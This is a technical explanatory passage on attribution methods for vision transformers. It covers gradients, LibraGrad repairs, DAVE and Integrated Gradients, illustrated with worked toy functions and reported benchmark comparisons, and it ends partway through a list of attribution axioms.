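# Input attribution for vision transformers: gradients, Integrated Gradients, KernelSHAP and layer-wise relevance propagation

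## What an attribution is, and what a vision transformer makes difficult

Input attribution methods explain a neural network's output on one input at a time. Given an image and a number the network computed from it, such as its score for the class "goldfinch", an attribution method scores each region of the image by how much it contributed to that number. People usually view these scores as a heatmap over the image. Developers use the heatmaps to check whether a classifier relies on the bird or on the branch it is sitting on. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) applies an attribution method to a network that grades diabetic eye disease, where a retina specialist may want to see which lesions contributed to a grade.

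Much of this work began with convolutional networks, which build their representation of an image from small neighbourhoods. The vision transformer (ViT) isn't restricted to small neighbourhoods, and this changes what a score for a region can mean. *DAVE* (Wróbel, Gairola et al., 2026) still describes stable, high-resolution attribution for these models as an open challenge.

### From image to tokens

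*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) applied the transformer, a network designed for text, to images with as few changes as possible. The network cuts an image of H × W pixels into N = HW/P² square patches, each P pixels on a side. A 224 × 224 image cut into 16-pixel squares has 14 rows of 14 patches, or 196 in total, and each colour patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers. A learned linear map turns those numbers into a vector, the patch's token. The network then adds a learned position vector to each token, because the later layers would otherwise have no record of where the patch came from.

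The model adds an extra token, the class token, to the front of the sequence. It starts as the same learned vector for every image. After the last layer, a classifier computes the class scores from this token alone.

Between the first tokens and the classifier lie the layers, 12 of them in the model called ViT-Base, and each layer has two steps. The attention step mixes tokens with one another. The second step, a small two-layer network (MLP), works on each token separately. For attention, learned linear maps produce three vectors from every token: a query, a key and a value. With these stacked into matrices Q, K and V, the output is

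softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V

where d is the length of a query or key vector. The product QKᵀ compares every token's query with every token's key, and division by √d keeps the results in a moderate range. The softmax turns each row of comparisons into positive weights that sum to 1. Multiplication by V then gives each token a weighted average of the values of all tokens. ViT-Base runs 12 such operations, called heads, side by side in every layer.

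Two other parts of the layer will matter for attribution. A residual connection adds the input of each step to its output, so a token keeps what it already held and the result of the step comes on top. LayerNorm, which precedes each step, shifts and rescales the entries of a token to a standard mean and spread, then applies a learned scale and offset. The rescaling factor depends on all the entries at once, so a change in one of them alters the others too. In symbols, for the tokens z entering a layer:

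z′ = z + Attention(LayerNorm(z))

z″ = z′ + MLP(LayerNorm(z′))

Only the attention step moves information from one token to another. Since the class token starts out identical for every image, everything in a class score that depends on the image must reach it through attention. This information can come from distant parts of the image even in the lowest layers. Dosovitskiy and colleagues measured how far across the image each attention head gathers information, and found that some heads in these layers already attend to most of the image. Other heads there attend mainly to nearby patches, and the distance grows with depth.

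### Targets, scores and baselines

The target T(x) is the number to be explained for an image x. In *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) define attribution for one chosen output neuron, usually the one for the correct class. The same definition works for a number inside the network, such as the activation of one unit at one token in a middle layer. An attribution is a list (a₁, …, a_N) with one score per patch, positive if the patch raised the target and negative if it lowered it. Some methods score every pixel value separately, in which case a patch's score is the sum of the 768 scores inside it.

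A patch's contribution is meaningful only in comparison with the patch's absence. Sundararajan and colleagues argue that when people blame a cause, they implicitly compare what happened with what would have happened without it. The input that represents absence is the baseline, x′. For object recognition they propose a black image; other common choices are the average image, a blurred copy, or noise. They want the target to be near zero at the baseline and the baseline to carry no signal of its own. The second condition is needed because a minutely altered photograph of a microscope can have an "elephant" score of zero, and if it were the baseline for an image of an elephant, the explanation would partly reflect the microscope.

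Every choice of baseline has a drawback. If the baseline is black, replacing a patch that is already black changes nothing, so the patch gets no credit however much the network relied on it. Pasting a grey square over part of a photograph creates visual artefacts. The review *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) mentions a proposal to fill the hole with plausible content from a generative model instead. This makes the picture more natural but changes what "absent" means.

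With a baseline in hand, the most direct score is the leave-one-out score:

LOOᵢ = T(x) − T(x with patch i replaced by the baseline)

You, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, use leave-one-out as the benchmark for faster methods. It needs one extra run of the network per patch, so 196 for the image above. That is manageable for a single picture but takes a lot of computation for a study of thousands of pictures and targets. Leave-one-out is appealing because it is causal in a plain sense, since it involves changing the input and recording what happens to the target. Most attribution methods don't do this. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of the field, warn that these methods compute associations relative to a chosen reference, and that these associations can be read causally only under assumptions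 that few studies state.

### Where a unit is active and what made it active

In the early layers of a convolutional network, a unit receives input only from a small window around its position, so a strong activation is decent evidence that something in that window caused it. A map of ViT token activations can't be read the same way, even though each token keeps its place in the grid from the first layer to the last. After one attention step, the token at position i holds its own earlier content plus a weighted sum of values from every position. If the weight on a distant token j is large, position i now holds content from patch j.

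A unit can be active far from the patches that caused the activity. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (Han, Kim and Kwak, 2025) studies features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite a layer's activations as a few active units, each meant to stand for one concept. One feature, which the researchers labelled "Despair", reached its highest activation at a patch of bare floor. Someone who looked only at that patch would have labelled it a floor detector. Attribution traced the activation to spilled pills elsewhere in the picture, and the feature fired only when the pills appeared together with a frowning face. Such mismatches were rare in the early layers and much more common in the later ones. The finding depends on the attribution method whose results were treated as the true causes and on the researchers' visual judgement, though tests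 that insert patches into a blank image in order of score gave it some independent support.

Two other lines of evidence support the same conclusion. *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers* (2026) compares the class token with each patch token and finds the highest similarity concentrated in the background from the start of training. The paper proposes that this happens because training rewards a correct label for the whole image and doesn't require a patch token to represent its own patch, so the network can store semantic information about the foreground in any token that attention can reach. In support of this explanation, the paper shows that restricting attention to local windows or using larger patches, which leaves fewer background tokens, moved the high scores back towards the object. Both changes slightly reduced accuracy.

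*Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) traces tokens with unusually long vectors to a sparse set of neurons. These tokens appear in uninformative areas such as uniform background, but earlier work showed that they carry information about the whole image. A heatmap of token activity can therefore highlight empty sky for reasons unrelated to the sky itself.

### Two small functions

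A real ViT is too large to check by hand, so it helps to have targets small enough to verify every score on paper. Two such targets are enough to show most of what goes wrong.

The first is f = x₁·x₂ + x₃ at the input (2, 3, 1), where f = 7. The baseline sets every input to zero, which makes f = 0. The function is a simplified attention step in which x₁ represents the attention weight, x₂ the value it multiplies, and x₃ what the residual connection adds. A real attention weight cannot exceed 1, but using 2 keeps the arithmetic in whole numbers. In an image, one patch might determine where attention goes while another supplies the content.

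The second is g = min(1, x₁ + x₂) at (1, 1), again with a zero baseline. Its output is 1, and either input alone would have been enough to produce it. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) uses a tiny network with this behaviour to show how methods fail when an output is saturated, meaning already at its maximum. A "face" unit that responds fully to either of two eyes would behave like g.

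| Function | Output at the input | Output at the baseline | Leave-one-out scores | Sum of scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f = x₁·x₂ + x₃ at (2, 3, 1) | 7 | 0 | (6, 6, 1) | 13 |
| g = min(1, x₁ + x₂) at (1, 1) | 1 | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 |

Setting either x₁ or x₂ to zero makes their product zero and lowers f from 7 to 1, so each gets a score of 6. Setting x₃ to zero lowers f by 1. The scores sum to 13, although the output is only 7, because the 6 units that x₁ and x₂ produce together are counted twice. The overcounting is worse for longer products. In an example from You et al., x₁·x₂·x₃ at (2, 3, 4) equals 24, and each input gets a leave-one-out score of 24, for a sum of 72.

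For g, leave-one-out undercounts instead. Removing either input alone leaves the output at 1, so both score zero, even though removing both lowers the output to 0. Leave-one-out overcounts when patches contribute jointly and misses patches that are redundant with each other.

Photographs have a lot of this second kind of redundancy, since neighbouring patches often show parts of one object. Ancona and colleagues occluded an image with grey squares of different sizes, and the heatmap concentrated on the main subject only when the squares were large. They also removed random sets of inputs from several image and text networks and compared the drop in output with the sum of the single-input scores. In every experiment, the correlation fell steadily as the sets grew. None of those networks was a transformer, but a ViT multiplies attention weights by values in every layer, so there is little reason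 to expect the sums to predict the drop any better there.

No choice of scores can fix this completely, because one number per input cannot also represent an interaction between inputs. To match every possible removal from f, the scores would have to satisfy a₁ = 6, a₂ = 6 and a₁ + a₂ = 6. For g, they would have to satisfy a₁ = 0, a₂ = 0 and a₁ + a₂ = 1. More generally, Ancona and colleagues prove that, for the methods they compare, the scores match the effect of every removal only if the model behaves linearly.

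We still need a rule for dividing the joint effect among the inputs. We can remove the inputs of f one at a time and credit each with the drop in f when it is removed, but the result depends on the order. The order x₁, x₂, x₃ gives (6, 0, 1), and starting with x₂ gives (0, 6, 1). Both lists sum to 7, as does an even split, (3, 3, 1). The function does not determine which split is right, so "causal credit" for a single patch is undefined until someone picks a rule.

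### What to ask of a sharing rule

Researchers have tried to narrow the choice by writing down properties that a good rule should have. Completeness requires the scores to account for the whole change in the target between baseline and input:

a₁ + a₂ + … + a_N = T(x) − T(x′)

For f the scores must sum to 7, and for g to 1, so leave-one-out fails on both. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) motivates completeness on the grounds that it gives meaning to the size and sign of a score. A patch with a score of 3 out of 7 accounts for three sevenths of the output. But completeness is weak on its own, because it fixes only the total and not how the total is divided. For f, both (7, 0, 0) and (3, 3, 1) satisfy it.

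The total and its division among the inputs also depend on the baseline. Sarpong and Commey use the example of the product x₁·x₂ at (1, 1). With a baseline of (0, 0), an even split gives each input a half. With a baseline of (1, 0), x₂ gets all the credit, because x₁ has the same value at the baseline and at (1, 1). The two answers do not conflict, because they describe changes from different baselines.

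Implementation invariance requires that two networks computing the same function receive the same attributions. For example, g can be written as min(1, x₁ + x₂) or as 1 − max(0, 1 − x₁ − x₂), and an invariant method must give both versions the same scores. Sundararajan and colleagues defend the requirement by arguing that training can produce different internal parameters for the same function, and that attributions should not depend on those differences. Leave-one-out meets the requirement because it uses only the network's outputs. The requirement is still open to doubt, since someone who wants to know how a particular network reached its answer may want scores that reflect its internal computation.

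Sarpong and Commey conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions, and the main families differ in which ones they make. Gradient methods score a patch by how fast the target changes when the patch's pixels change very slightly. Integrated Gradients adds up these gradients along a straight path from the baseline to the image, which makes the scores complete. KernelSHAP hides many sets of patches and fits scores that approximate each patch's average effect over all the orders in which patches could be added. Attention maps use the weights softmax(QKᵀ/√d) as scores and ignore the values those weights multiply. Layer-wise relevance propagation starts with the target's value and divides it among the inputs of one layer after another, using rules designed to keep the total constant.

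## Gradient methods and why they go wrong in transformers

Computing the gradient takes the least computation of any way to score the regions of an image. Backpropagation, which is also used to train the network, runs through the layers in reverse and returns the derivative of the target with respect to every pixel value at once. This takes one forward run and one backward run, whereas leave-one-out takes 196 extra runs. In vision transformers the resulting scores are often poor, mostly because of a few operations inside each layer.

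### From derivatives to patch scores

For a pixel value xⱼ, the plain gradient score is

gⱼ = ∂T/∂xⱼ

*SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) describes the gradient at a pixel as the difference a tiny change in that pixel would make to the class score. For f = x₁·x₂ + x₃ at (2, 3, 1), the three derivatives are x₂, x₁ and 1, so the gradient is (3, 2, 1). These numbers measure how sensitive f is to each input, rather than how much each input contributed. In a linear model, for example, the gradient is the list of weights, which is the same for every image, and an input of zero contributes nothing even if its weight is large.

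Input×Gradient multiplies each derivative by the value of the input:

aⱼ = xⱼ · ∂T/∂xⱼ

In a linear model, this is exactly what each input adds to the output. On f it gives (6, 6, 1), the same scores as leave-one-out, because f is linear in each input when the other two stay fixed, so the slope exactly predicts the effect of removing one input. The scores therefore double count just as leave-one-out does, and they sum to 13, which is 6 more than the output of 7.

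Multiplying the gradient by the input implies a baseline of zero. As with a black baseline, a pixel with the value zero gets no score, whatever its gradient. If preprocessing subtracts the average colour first, average-coloured pixels get no score instead. The maps look sharper after the multiplication, but some of that sharpness may come from edges in the photograph itself.

Both methods produce 768 numbers for a 16×16-pixel colour patch, which are commonly pooled by adding either the signed values or their absolute values. Adding signed values preserves the total over the image, so it suits Input×Gradient, whose scores are supposed to be shares of the output. Adding absolute values shows where the network is sensitive but does not preserve the total. If a patch contains scores of +5 and −5, the signed sum is 0 and the absolute sum is 10. For plain gradients on ImageNet photographs, Smilkov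 and colleagues found that absolute values gave clearer pictures. They attribute this to the sign depending on context, since the gradient is negative for a dark ball on a bright background and positive for a white ball on a dark one. They also found that a few pixels had gradients far above the rest, and capped values at the 99th percentile to keep the rest of the heatmap visible. Without a cap, one such pixel can largely determine the score of its whole patch.

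Some ViT implementations multiply each patch's initial token embedding, instead of its pixels, by the corresponding gradient and sum the entries. The result differs slightly from the pixel sum. The embedding is a linear map of the pixels plus a bias and a position vector, so the embedding sum also credits the patch for the bias and its position.

### Saturation and noise

At (1, 1), x₁ + x₂ is 2, so the function g = min(1, x₁ + x₂) is saturated at its maximum of 1. A tiny change to either input doesn't change the output, so the gradient and Input×Gradient are both (0, 0). Neither attributes any of the output to the inputs, because a gradient measures only the effect of very small changes.

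Noise is a separate problem. Smilkov and colleagues took a photograph and moved it gradually towards a slightly noisy copy that a person could not tell apart from the original. The network classified every image along the way correctly, yet the derivatives for a single pixel's red, green and blue values changed a lot. A gradient taken at one exact point can therefore reflect a fluctuation that has little to do with what the image shows. SmoothGrad averages over the neighbourhood:

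SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) Σₛ g(x + εₛ), with εₛ drawn from N(0, σ²)

Here n is the number of noisy copies and σ is the strength of the noise. Smilkov and colleagues recommended a σ of 10–20% of the range of pixel values and saw little change beyond 50 copies. They compared maps for 200 images by eye, mostly because no ground truth exists for such maps. Their image classifier was a convolutional network.

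SmoothGrad doesn't improve the scores for either toy function. The gradient of f is linear in the inputs, so zero-mean noise averages out and the result is (3, 2, 1) again. For g, noise of 15% on inputs between 0 and 1 pushes x₁ + x₂ below the ceiling about once in a million samples, so the scores stay almost zero. Larger noise would push more samples below the ceiling, where the gradient is nonzero, but it would also take the samples further from any real image. *AdaptGrad* (2024) shows that SmoothGrad already has this problem at ordinary settings, where some samples fall outside the valid range of pixel values and add noise of their own, in a proportion as high as 12.6%.

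An older explanation for noisy gradients comes from research on training. In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) built untrained networks that took one number as input and plotted the gradient at 256 evenly spaced points. Neighbouring points had related gradients in a shallow network, but in a 24-layer network without residual connections the gradients looked like white noise, with each value unrelated to the next. They proved that the correlation between gradients at two typical inputs falls as 1/2ᴸ for L layers, or about one in 17 million for 24 layers. Residual connections combined with batch normalisation, which rescales each unit using statistics from many inputs, slow the fall to roughly 1/√L, or about 0.2 for 24 layers.

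ViT-Base has 24 residual steps, two in each of its 12 layers, so the second figure is the closer guide. It's still rough, because the proof covers newly initialized networks of ReLU units, which output max(0, u), and Balduzzi and colleagues expect shattering to decrease during training. Shattering may explain some of the graininess in a trained ViT's gradient map, but it can't explain why f gets 13 units of credit for an output of 7.

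### Counting the biases

If we multiply every input by a factor k, the sum of the Input×Gradient scores is the rate at which the output changes with k at k = 1. This follows from the chain rule, which gives the rate as Σⱼ xⱼ · ∂T/∂xⱼ. In a ReLU network without biases, multiplying all the inputs by a positive k multiplies the output by k, so T(kx) = k·T(x). The derivative with respect to k is then T(x), so the scores add up to the output.

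Real networks have biases, the constants that a layer adds after its linear map. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, treat them as extra inputs, so that the same argument gives

T(x) = Σⱼ xⱼ · ∂T/∂xⱼ + Σₘ bₘ · ∂T/∂bₘ

where the second sum runs over every bias in the network. This is FullGrad. The bias terms can be substantial: *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a review, cites a finding that a model using only its bias term still reached more than 30% accuracy on CIFAR-100, a test with 100 classes. The total is also a different one from completeness as the previous section defined it. Sarpong and Commey note that FullGrad sums to T(x), including what the biases produce at an all-zero input, and not to T(x) − T(x′).

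Written as 1 − max(0, 1 − x₁ − x₂), g has two biases, both equal to 1. At (1, 1) the ReLU is off and the output is the outer constant, so FullGrad gives that bias the full score of 1 and everything else zero. Srinivas and Fleuret use a one-input version of this function and regard the result as a better treatment of saturation than choosing a baseline. The scores sum to the output, but they don't show which eye made the face unit respond. FullGrad also fails implementation invariance, because its scores depend on how the network computes the function. If we rewrite g as x₁ + x₂ − max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1), the credit moves to the bias inside the ReLU.

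In a convolutional network, each bias acts at every position of a grid, so its terms can be drawn as a map. FullGrad makes its heatmap by taking the absolute values of the input map and all the bias maps, rescaling each map to between 0 and 1, enlarging it to the size of the image and adding the maps together. After these steps, the values no longer sum exactly to the network's output. According to the 2024 review, the practical version also leaves out the biases of fully connected layers.

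Other activation functions need a correction. Srinivas and Fleuret replace a curved function with its tangent at the current input and call the tangent's offset an implicit bias. With implicit biases included, the sum is correct by definition for any network. For the product in f, the offset is −6, and 13 − 6 = 7. An attribution should assign this −6 to an input, but nothing indicates which one.

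### What products and normalisation do to the total

In *LibraGrad*, Mehri, Baghshah and Pilehvar (2025) ask which parts of a transformer keep the FullGrad sum equal to the output without implicit biases. They start with locally affine functions, which have the form Wx + b in a small region around the input. Linear maps, convolutions, average pooling and ReLU (except at zero) are all locally affine, and each preserves this equality. Chaining or adding functions that preserve it gives another function that does, and the case of addition covers residual connections. Classical convolutional networks consist entirely of such parts. Mehri and colleagues think this is why gradients worked well for those networks, though saturation and noise affect gradients there too.

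A transformer layer also multiplies and divides. For the product of two functions u and v that each satisfy the equation, the product rule gives

∂(u·v)/∂xⱼ = v · ∂u/∂xⱼ + u · ∂v/∂xⱼ

When we multiply by xⱼ and sum over the inputs, again treating biases as inputs, the first term becomes v·u because the scores of u add up to u. The second term likewise becomes u·v, so the total is 2uv, twice the output. In f, the product x₁·x₂ contributes 6 to the output but receives a total attribution of 12.

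If the entire target were one product, the doubling would be harmless, because every score would double and the ranking of the patches would stay the same. It does harm when another path is added to the product, because that path's credit does not double. In f, the residual input x₃ supplies one seventh of the output but receives only one thirteenth of the credit. Every attention step in a ViT has a residual connection that adds such a path. Attention isn't an exact case of doubling, because the softmax that produces the weights does not satisfy the equation either, but the extra credit arises in the same way, since the gradient includes one term for the values and another for the weights.

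LayerNorm has the opposite effect. Leave out its learned scale and offset, which are affine, and take a token with N entries xᵢ, mean μ and variance σ². LayerNorm first computes yᵢ = xᵢ − μ and then zᵢ = yᵢ/s, with s = √(σ² + ε), where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The subtraction is linear, so its scores add up to yᵢ. The derivative of the division is

∂zᵢ/∂yⱼ = δᵢⱼ/s − yᵢyⱼ/(N·s³)

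where δᵢⱼ is 1 if i = j and 0 otherwise. The second term appears because changing any entry changes s. Multiplying by yⱼ and summing over j, with Σⱼ yⱼ² = N·σ², gives

yᵢ/s − yᵢσ²/s³ = yᵢ(s² − σ²)/s³ = yᵢ·ε/s³

The output was yᵢ/s, so the scores add up to a fraction ε/s² of the output. With a variance of 1 and ε = 0.000001, this fraction is about one millionth. The scaling argument gives the same result without algebra. Doubling a token doubles its mean and its spread, but LayerNorm removes both, so the output stays the same.

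The individual entries of the token can still have sizeable Input×Gradient scores, but they cancel when we pool them into one score for the patch. In the last layer of a ViT, a patch token can influence the class score only through the class token's attention, which comes after LayerNorm. Every patch token at the input to that layer therefore has a pooled score near zero, even one that supplies all the evidence for the class. In earlier layers, the residual connections still carry attribution, so the map at the image isn't blank, but the attribution is divided incorrectly between the paths.

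### Repairing the backward pass

The LibraGrad repairs change only how the backward pass computes derivatives, so the network's output stays the same. Where a factor that depends on the input causes a problem, the backward pass treats it as a constant, which PyTorch's `detach` command does. With these factors fixed, the network becomes a linear function that is exact for the given image, with different coefficients for each image.

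| Operation | Total of the ordinary scores, biases included | Repair in the backward pass |
|---|---|---|
| Linear map, ReLU, residual sum | Equal to the output | None |
| Product of two branches | Twice the output | Halve the gradient of each branch |
| Attention | Generally not equal to the output | Hold the softmax weights constant |
| GELU and SiLU activations | Generally not equal to the output | Hold the gate constant |
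| LayerNorm | Almost zero | Hold the denominator constant |

GELU and SiLU are smooth variants of ReLU that multiply their input by a gate between 0 and 1. At an input of 1, SiLU outputs 0.731, while Input×Gradient gives 0.928. In designs such as SwiGLU, where an MLP splits into two branches and multiplies their outputs, Mehri and colleagues halve each branch's gradient, though any two factors that add up to 1 would restore the total. They don't halve the attention gradient because the proof requires both branches to satisfy the equation, and the softmax does not. Some LRP rules for transformers hold the same quantities constant.

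In f, x₁ stands for the attention weight. If the backward pass holds it constant, x₁ gets a score of 0, x₂ gets 2 × 3 = 6 and x₃ gets 1. The scores (0, 6, 1) sum to 7. Splitting the 6 equally between x₁ and x₂ would give (3, 3, 1), which also sums to 7.

| Method | Scores on f (output 7) | Scores on g (output 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | (3, 2, 1) | (0, 0) |
| SmoothGrad | (3, 2, 1) | close to (0, 0) |
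| Input×Gradient | (6, 6, 1) | (0, 0) |
| FullGrad, without implicit biases | (6, 6, 1) | (0, 0), and 1 for a bias |
| Input×Gradient, attention weight held constant | (0, 6, 1) | (0, 0) |
| Input×Gradient, product halved | (3, 3, 1) | (0, 0) |

A score of zero for the attention weight, x₁, is wrong as a prediction of what happens when x₁ alone is removed, since the leave-one-out score is 6. It is defensible as a way of dividing the output, because removing x₂ first and then x₁ gives the same scores, (0, 6, 1), as the previous section showed. Holding the attention weights constant amounts to a decision to credit the content but not the weights that select it.

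In a real ViT, most patches supply content as well as influencing attention, so they keep some credit when attention weights are held constant. Patches that mainly influence attention can lose theirs. The "Despair" feature that Han and colleagues studied fired when spilled pills appeared together with a frowning face. If the face worked by directing attention to the pills, a map with constant attention weights could give the face no credit, and the reader would conclude that pills alone were enough. The LibraGrad proofs don't show whether this matters, because they concern only the sum of the attributions, and both (0, 6, 1) and (3, 3, 1) have the correct sum.

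Experiments can at least test whether discarding the softmax gradient is better than keeping it unchanged. Mehri and colleagues switched off individual repairs on EVA2-S, a small ViT with SwiGLU branches. They used FullGrad+, a variant that adds up Input×Gradient maps from the input of every layer along with the bias terms. They removed patches from the highest score to the lowest and recorded how often the network still predicted its original label. They report 100 minus the area under the resulting curve, so higher is better. They removed patches by leaving out their tokens rather than painting them black, which also works for patches that were already black.

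| Repairs in use | Deletion score | Match with object outlines |
|---|---|---|
| All | 71.7 | 79.4 |
| All but activation gates | 71.6 | 79.3 |
| All, but bias terms left out | 71.5 | 79.2 |
| All but SwiGLU halving | 67.0 | 71.1 |
| All but attention | 65.2 | 72.2 |
| All but attention and LayerNorm | 61.2 | 66.2 |
| All but LayerNorm | 49.9 | 72.1 |
| None | 48.0 | 51.5 |

The LayerNorm repair matters most for deletion. Without it, the score falls almost to the level of the unrepaired method, as expected from the derivation. The attention repair improves the score by 6.5 points, so on this model ignoring the softmax gradient works better than using it unscaled. No row tests a scaled-down softmax gradient, which would be a more informative comparison with setting it to zero. The bias terms are necessary for the proof but hardly affect the result.

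The repairs also interact. Removing the attention and LayerNorm repairs together damages the deletion score less than removing the LayerNorm repair alone, so the drop from removing one repair doesn't measure what it would achieve by itself. Their ranking also depends on the test. When Mehri and colleagues compared the maps with outlines of the objects, the attention and LayerNorm repairs mattered equally, and the SwiGLU repair mattered slightly more.

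These figures come from a single small model, but the full set of repairs also helped FullGrad+ on the six larger ViTs in the main comparison and on MLP-Mixer, which has no attention. That supports the view that attention isn't the only cause of the problem. The benefit is less consistent for plain Input×Gradient. On ViT-Base, the repairs raised its deletion score from 34.4 to 38.6 for ImageNet photographs but lowered it from 25.5 to 21.6 for MURA X-rays.

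The repairs don't address FullGrad+'s further assumption that a middle-layer token still represents the patch at the same grid position. FullGrad+ assigns the token's score to that patch, although the token may by then hold content from elsewhere in the image. Input×Gradient at the pixels avoids this problem because it propagates the derivatives all the way back to the input.

### Removing the patch grid

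A map can have the right total and still be hard to read. At the level of pixels, ViT attributions often show a faint grid with the spacing of the patches. DAVE, which Wróbel and colleagues presented at the ICML 2026 conference, tries to remove this grid along with the unstable part of the gradient. The method starts by writing each layer as

F(X) = L(X)X + B

where L(X) is a linear operation whose coefficients depend on the input X, and B is a bias. For attention, L(X) contains the softmax weights and the learned maps for values and output. For LayerNorm, it subtracts the mean and divides by the current spread. The derivative then has two parts:

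DF = L(X) + (DL(X))X

The first part is the operation that the layer applied to this image, which Wróbel and colleagues call the effective transformation. The second describes how that operation would change if the image changed slightly. They argue that this second part amplifies small fluctuations, so DAVE drops it. In attention, GELU and LayerNorm, dropping it means holding constant the same quantities as LibraGrad does, and it also gives (0, 6, 1) on f. LibraGrad uses this rule to correct the attributions' totals, while DAVE uses it to reduce instability. DAVE's published comparisons don't include LibraGrad, so they can't show how much DAVE's later steps add to this shared one.

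Those later steps deal with the grid. DAVE flips the image at random, rotates it by up to 20 degrees and shifts it by up to a tenth of its width or height, then computes the effective transformation W of the whole network and undoes the flip, rotation and shift on the resulting map. The patch grid stays fixed to the frame while the bird moves with the image. After the reversal, the bird's scores line up from one copy to the next and the grid lines do not, so averaging fades the grid. Wróbel and colleagues settled on 20 degrees because the networks' class probabilities changed little within that range. With a random spatial change τ and random noise ε, the final map is

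DAVE(x) = x ⊙ E[τ⁻¹(W(τ(x + ε)))]

where E is the average over the samples and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry.

For standard ViTs the noise is strong. Each sample mixes the image with noise in varying proportions, at most halving the original pixel values and adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.87 on the network's input scale. The method uses 50 samples, so it takes about 50 times as much compute as one gradient. Averaging also means that the attributions are no longer guaranteed to sum to the original output, because each W is exact only for its own altered copy, while DAVE multiplies the average W by the original image.

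Most of the evidence for DAVE concerns whether its maps highlight the right part of an image. In the grid pointing game, Wróbel and colleagues joined four photographs of different classes into a 2 × 2 grid and measured how much of the positive score for a class fell in that class's quarter. A uniform map would score 25%. On ViT-Base, Input×Gradient scored 32.7%, SmoothGrad 34.3%, the best competing method 58.4% and DAVE 60.2%. DAVE's lead over the best competing method was larger on two versions of DeiT, a ViT with a different training recipe, at 8.1 points on the original and 11.9 on DeiT III. On DINO, which learns without labels, the lead was 1.3 points. SmoothGrad's small gain over Input×Gradient suggests that averaging ordinary gradients isn't enough.

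A second test measured the share of positive score inside a box drawn around the object. DAVE led on three of the four models but trailed an LRP method on ViT-Base, 78.6% to 80.8%. This test is reliable only if the network relies on the object. If a classifier recognised goldfinches by the branches they perch on, an accurate map would score lower. The grid game is less affected by this problem, because the branch lies in the same quarter as the bird.

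Wróbel and colleagues also removed pixels in order of score, starting with the lowest, and recorded the class probability. DAVE's probability curves stayed flattest on ViT-Base and DeiT III, which means the network depended little on the pixels DAVE ranked low. However, the test sets removed pixels to zero, and DAVE multiplies its scores by the pixel values. Pixels already close to zero therefore tend to get small scores, and setting them to zero barely alters the image. This gives DAVE an advantage over attention-based methods that is unrelated to how well it identifies what the network uses, although Input×Gradient and Integrated Gradients have the same advantage and still did worse.

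## Integrated Gradients

When the class score has saturated, its gradient at the photograph can be close to zero even for pixels that raised the score. Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues introduced in 2017, averages the gradients at many points between a baseline, such as a black image, and the photograph. If the score is near zero for the baseline and high for the photograph, it has to rise somewhere in between, and the gradients there show which pixels raised it.

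### The path integral

The method moves from the baseline x′ to the image x in a straight line. At a fraction α of the way, the input is x′ + α(x − x′). With a black baseline, these inputs are dimmed copies of the photograph. The score of input i is

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂T/∂xᵢ(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

The integral is the average slope of the target along the line, and the factor in front is the distance that input i travels.

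To see why the scores are complete, write u(α) for the target's value at the point α. The chain rule gives

u′(α) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂T/∂xᵢ

Integrating the right side from 0 to 1 gives the sum of the scores, and integrating the left side gives u(1) − u(0). So

Σᵢ IGᵢ(x) = T(x) − T(x′)

This is the fundamental theorem of calculus for line integrals. It holds for any smooth path between the two endpoints, so a curved path also gives complete scores, though usually different ones.

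For f = x₁·x₂ + x₃, the line from zero to (2, 3, 1) passes through (2α, 3α, α), where the derivatives are 3α, 2α and 1. Their averages over the line are 1.5, 1 and 1. Multiplying these by the distances 2, 3 and 1 gives (3, 3, 1), which sums to 7. Input×Gradient counts the product twice because it uses the derivatives at the end of the line, which for x₁ and x₂ are 3 and 2, twice their averages.

For g = min(1, x₁ + x₂), the line from the baseline (0, 0) to the image (1, 1) consists of the points (α, α), and x₁ + x₂ reaches 1 at α = 0.5. Both partial derivatives are 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second, so Integrated Gradients gives each input a score of 0.5. The ordinary gradient at the image is zero because g is constant around that point.

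The credit for f splits evenly because both factors appear once. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn show that, with a zero baseline, each factor of a product gets credit in proportion to its exponent. For x₁²·x₂ at (2, 3), which equals 12, the scores are 8 and 4.

The result is more debatable for min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3) with a zero baseline, an example from Sundararajan and colleagues. x₁ is the smaller input along the whole line, so it gets the full score of 1 and x₂ gets 0, even though removing x₂ alone would lower the output to 0. A patch can therefore be necessary for the target and still score zero if another patch is the limiting one along the whole line. The obvious alternative is to split the credit evenly, and Sundararajan and colleagues concede that the choice between the two is somewhat subjective.

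### The axioms and the uniqueness claim

Sundararajan and colleagues argued from axioms because they distrusted experiments. If removing the top-scoring pixels barely lowers the class score, the attribution method may be wrong, the network may be behaving oddly, or the altered image may be unlike anything in training, and they found no test that could tell these apart. Besides completeness and implementation invariance, they proposed four conditions:

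- Sensitivity: if the image and the baseline differ in a single input and the target differs too, that input gets a non-zero score.
- Dummy: an input on which the function does not depend gets zero.
- Linearity: the scores for aT₁ + bT₂ are a times the scores for T₁ plus b times the scores for T₂.
- Symmetry preservation: if swapping two inputs never changes the function, and they have equal values in the image and equal values in the baseline, they get equal scores.

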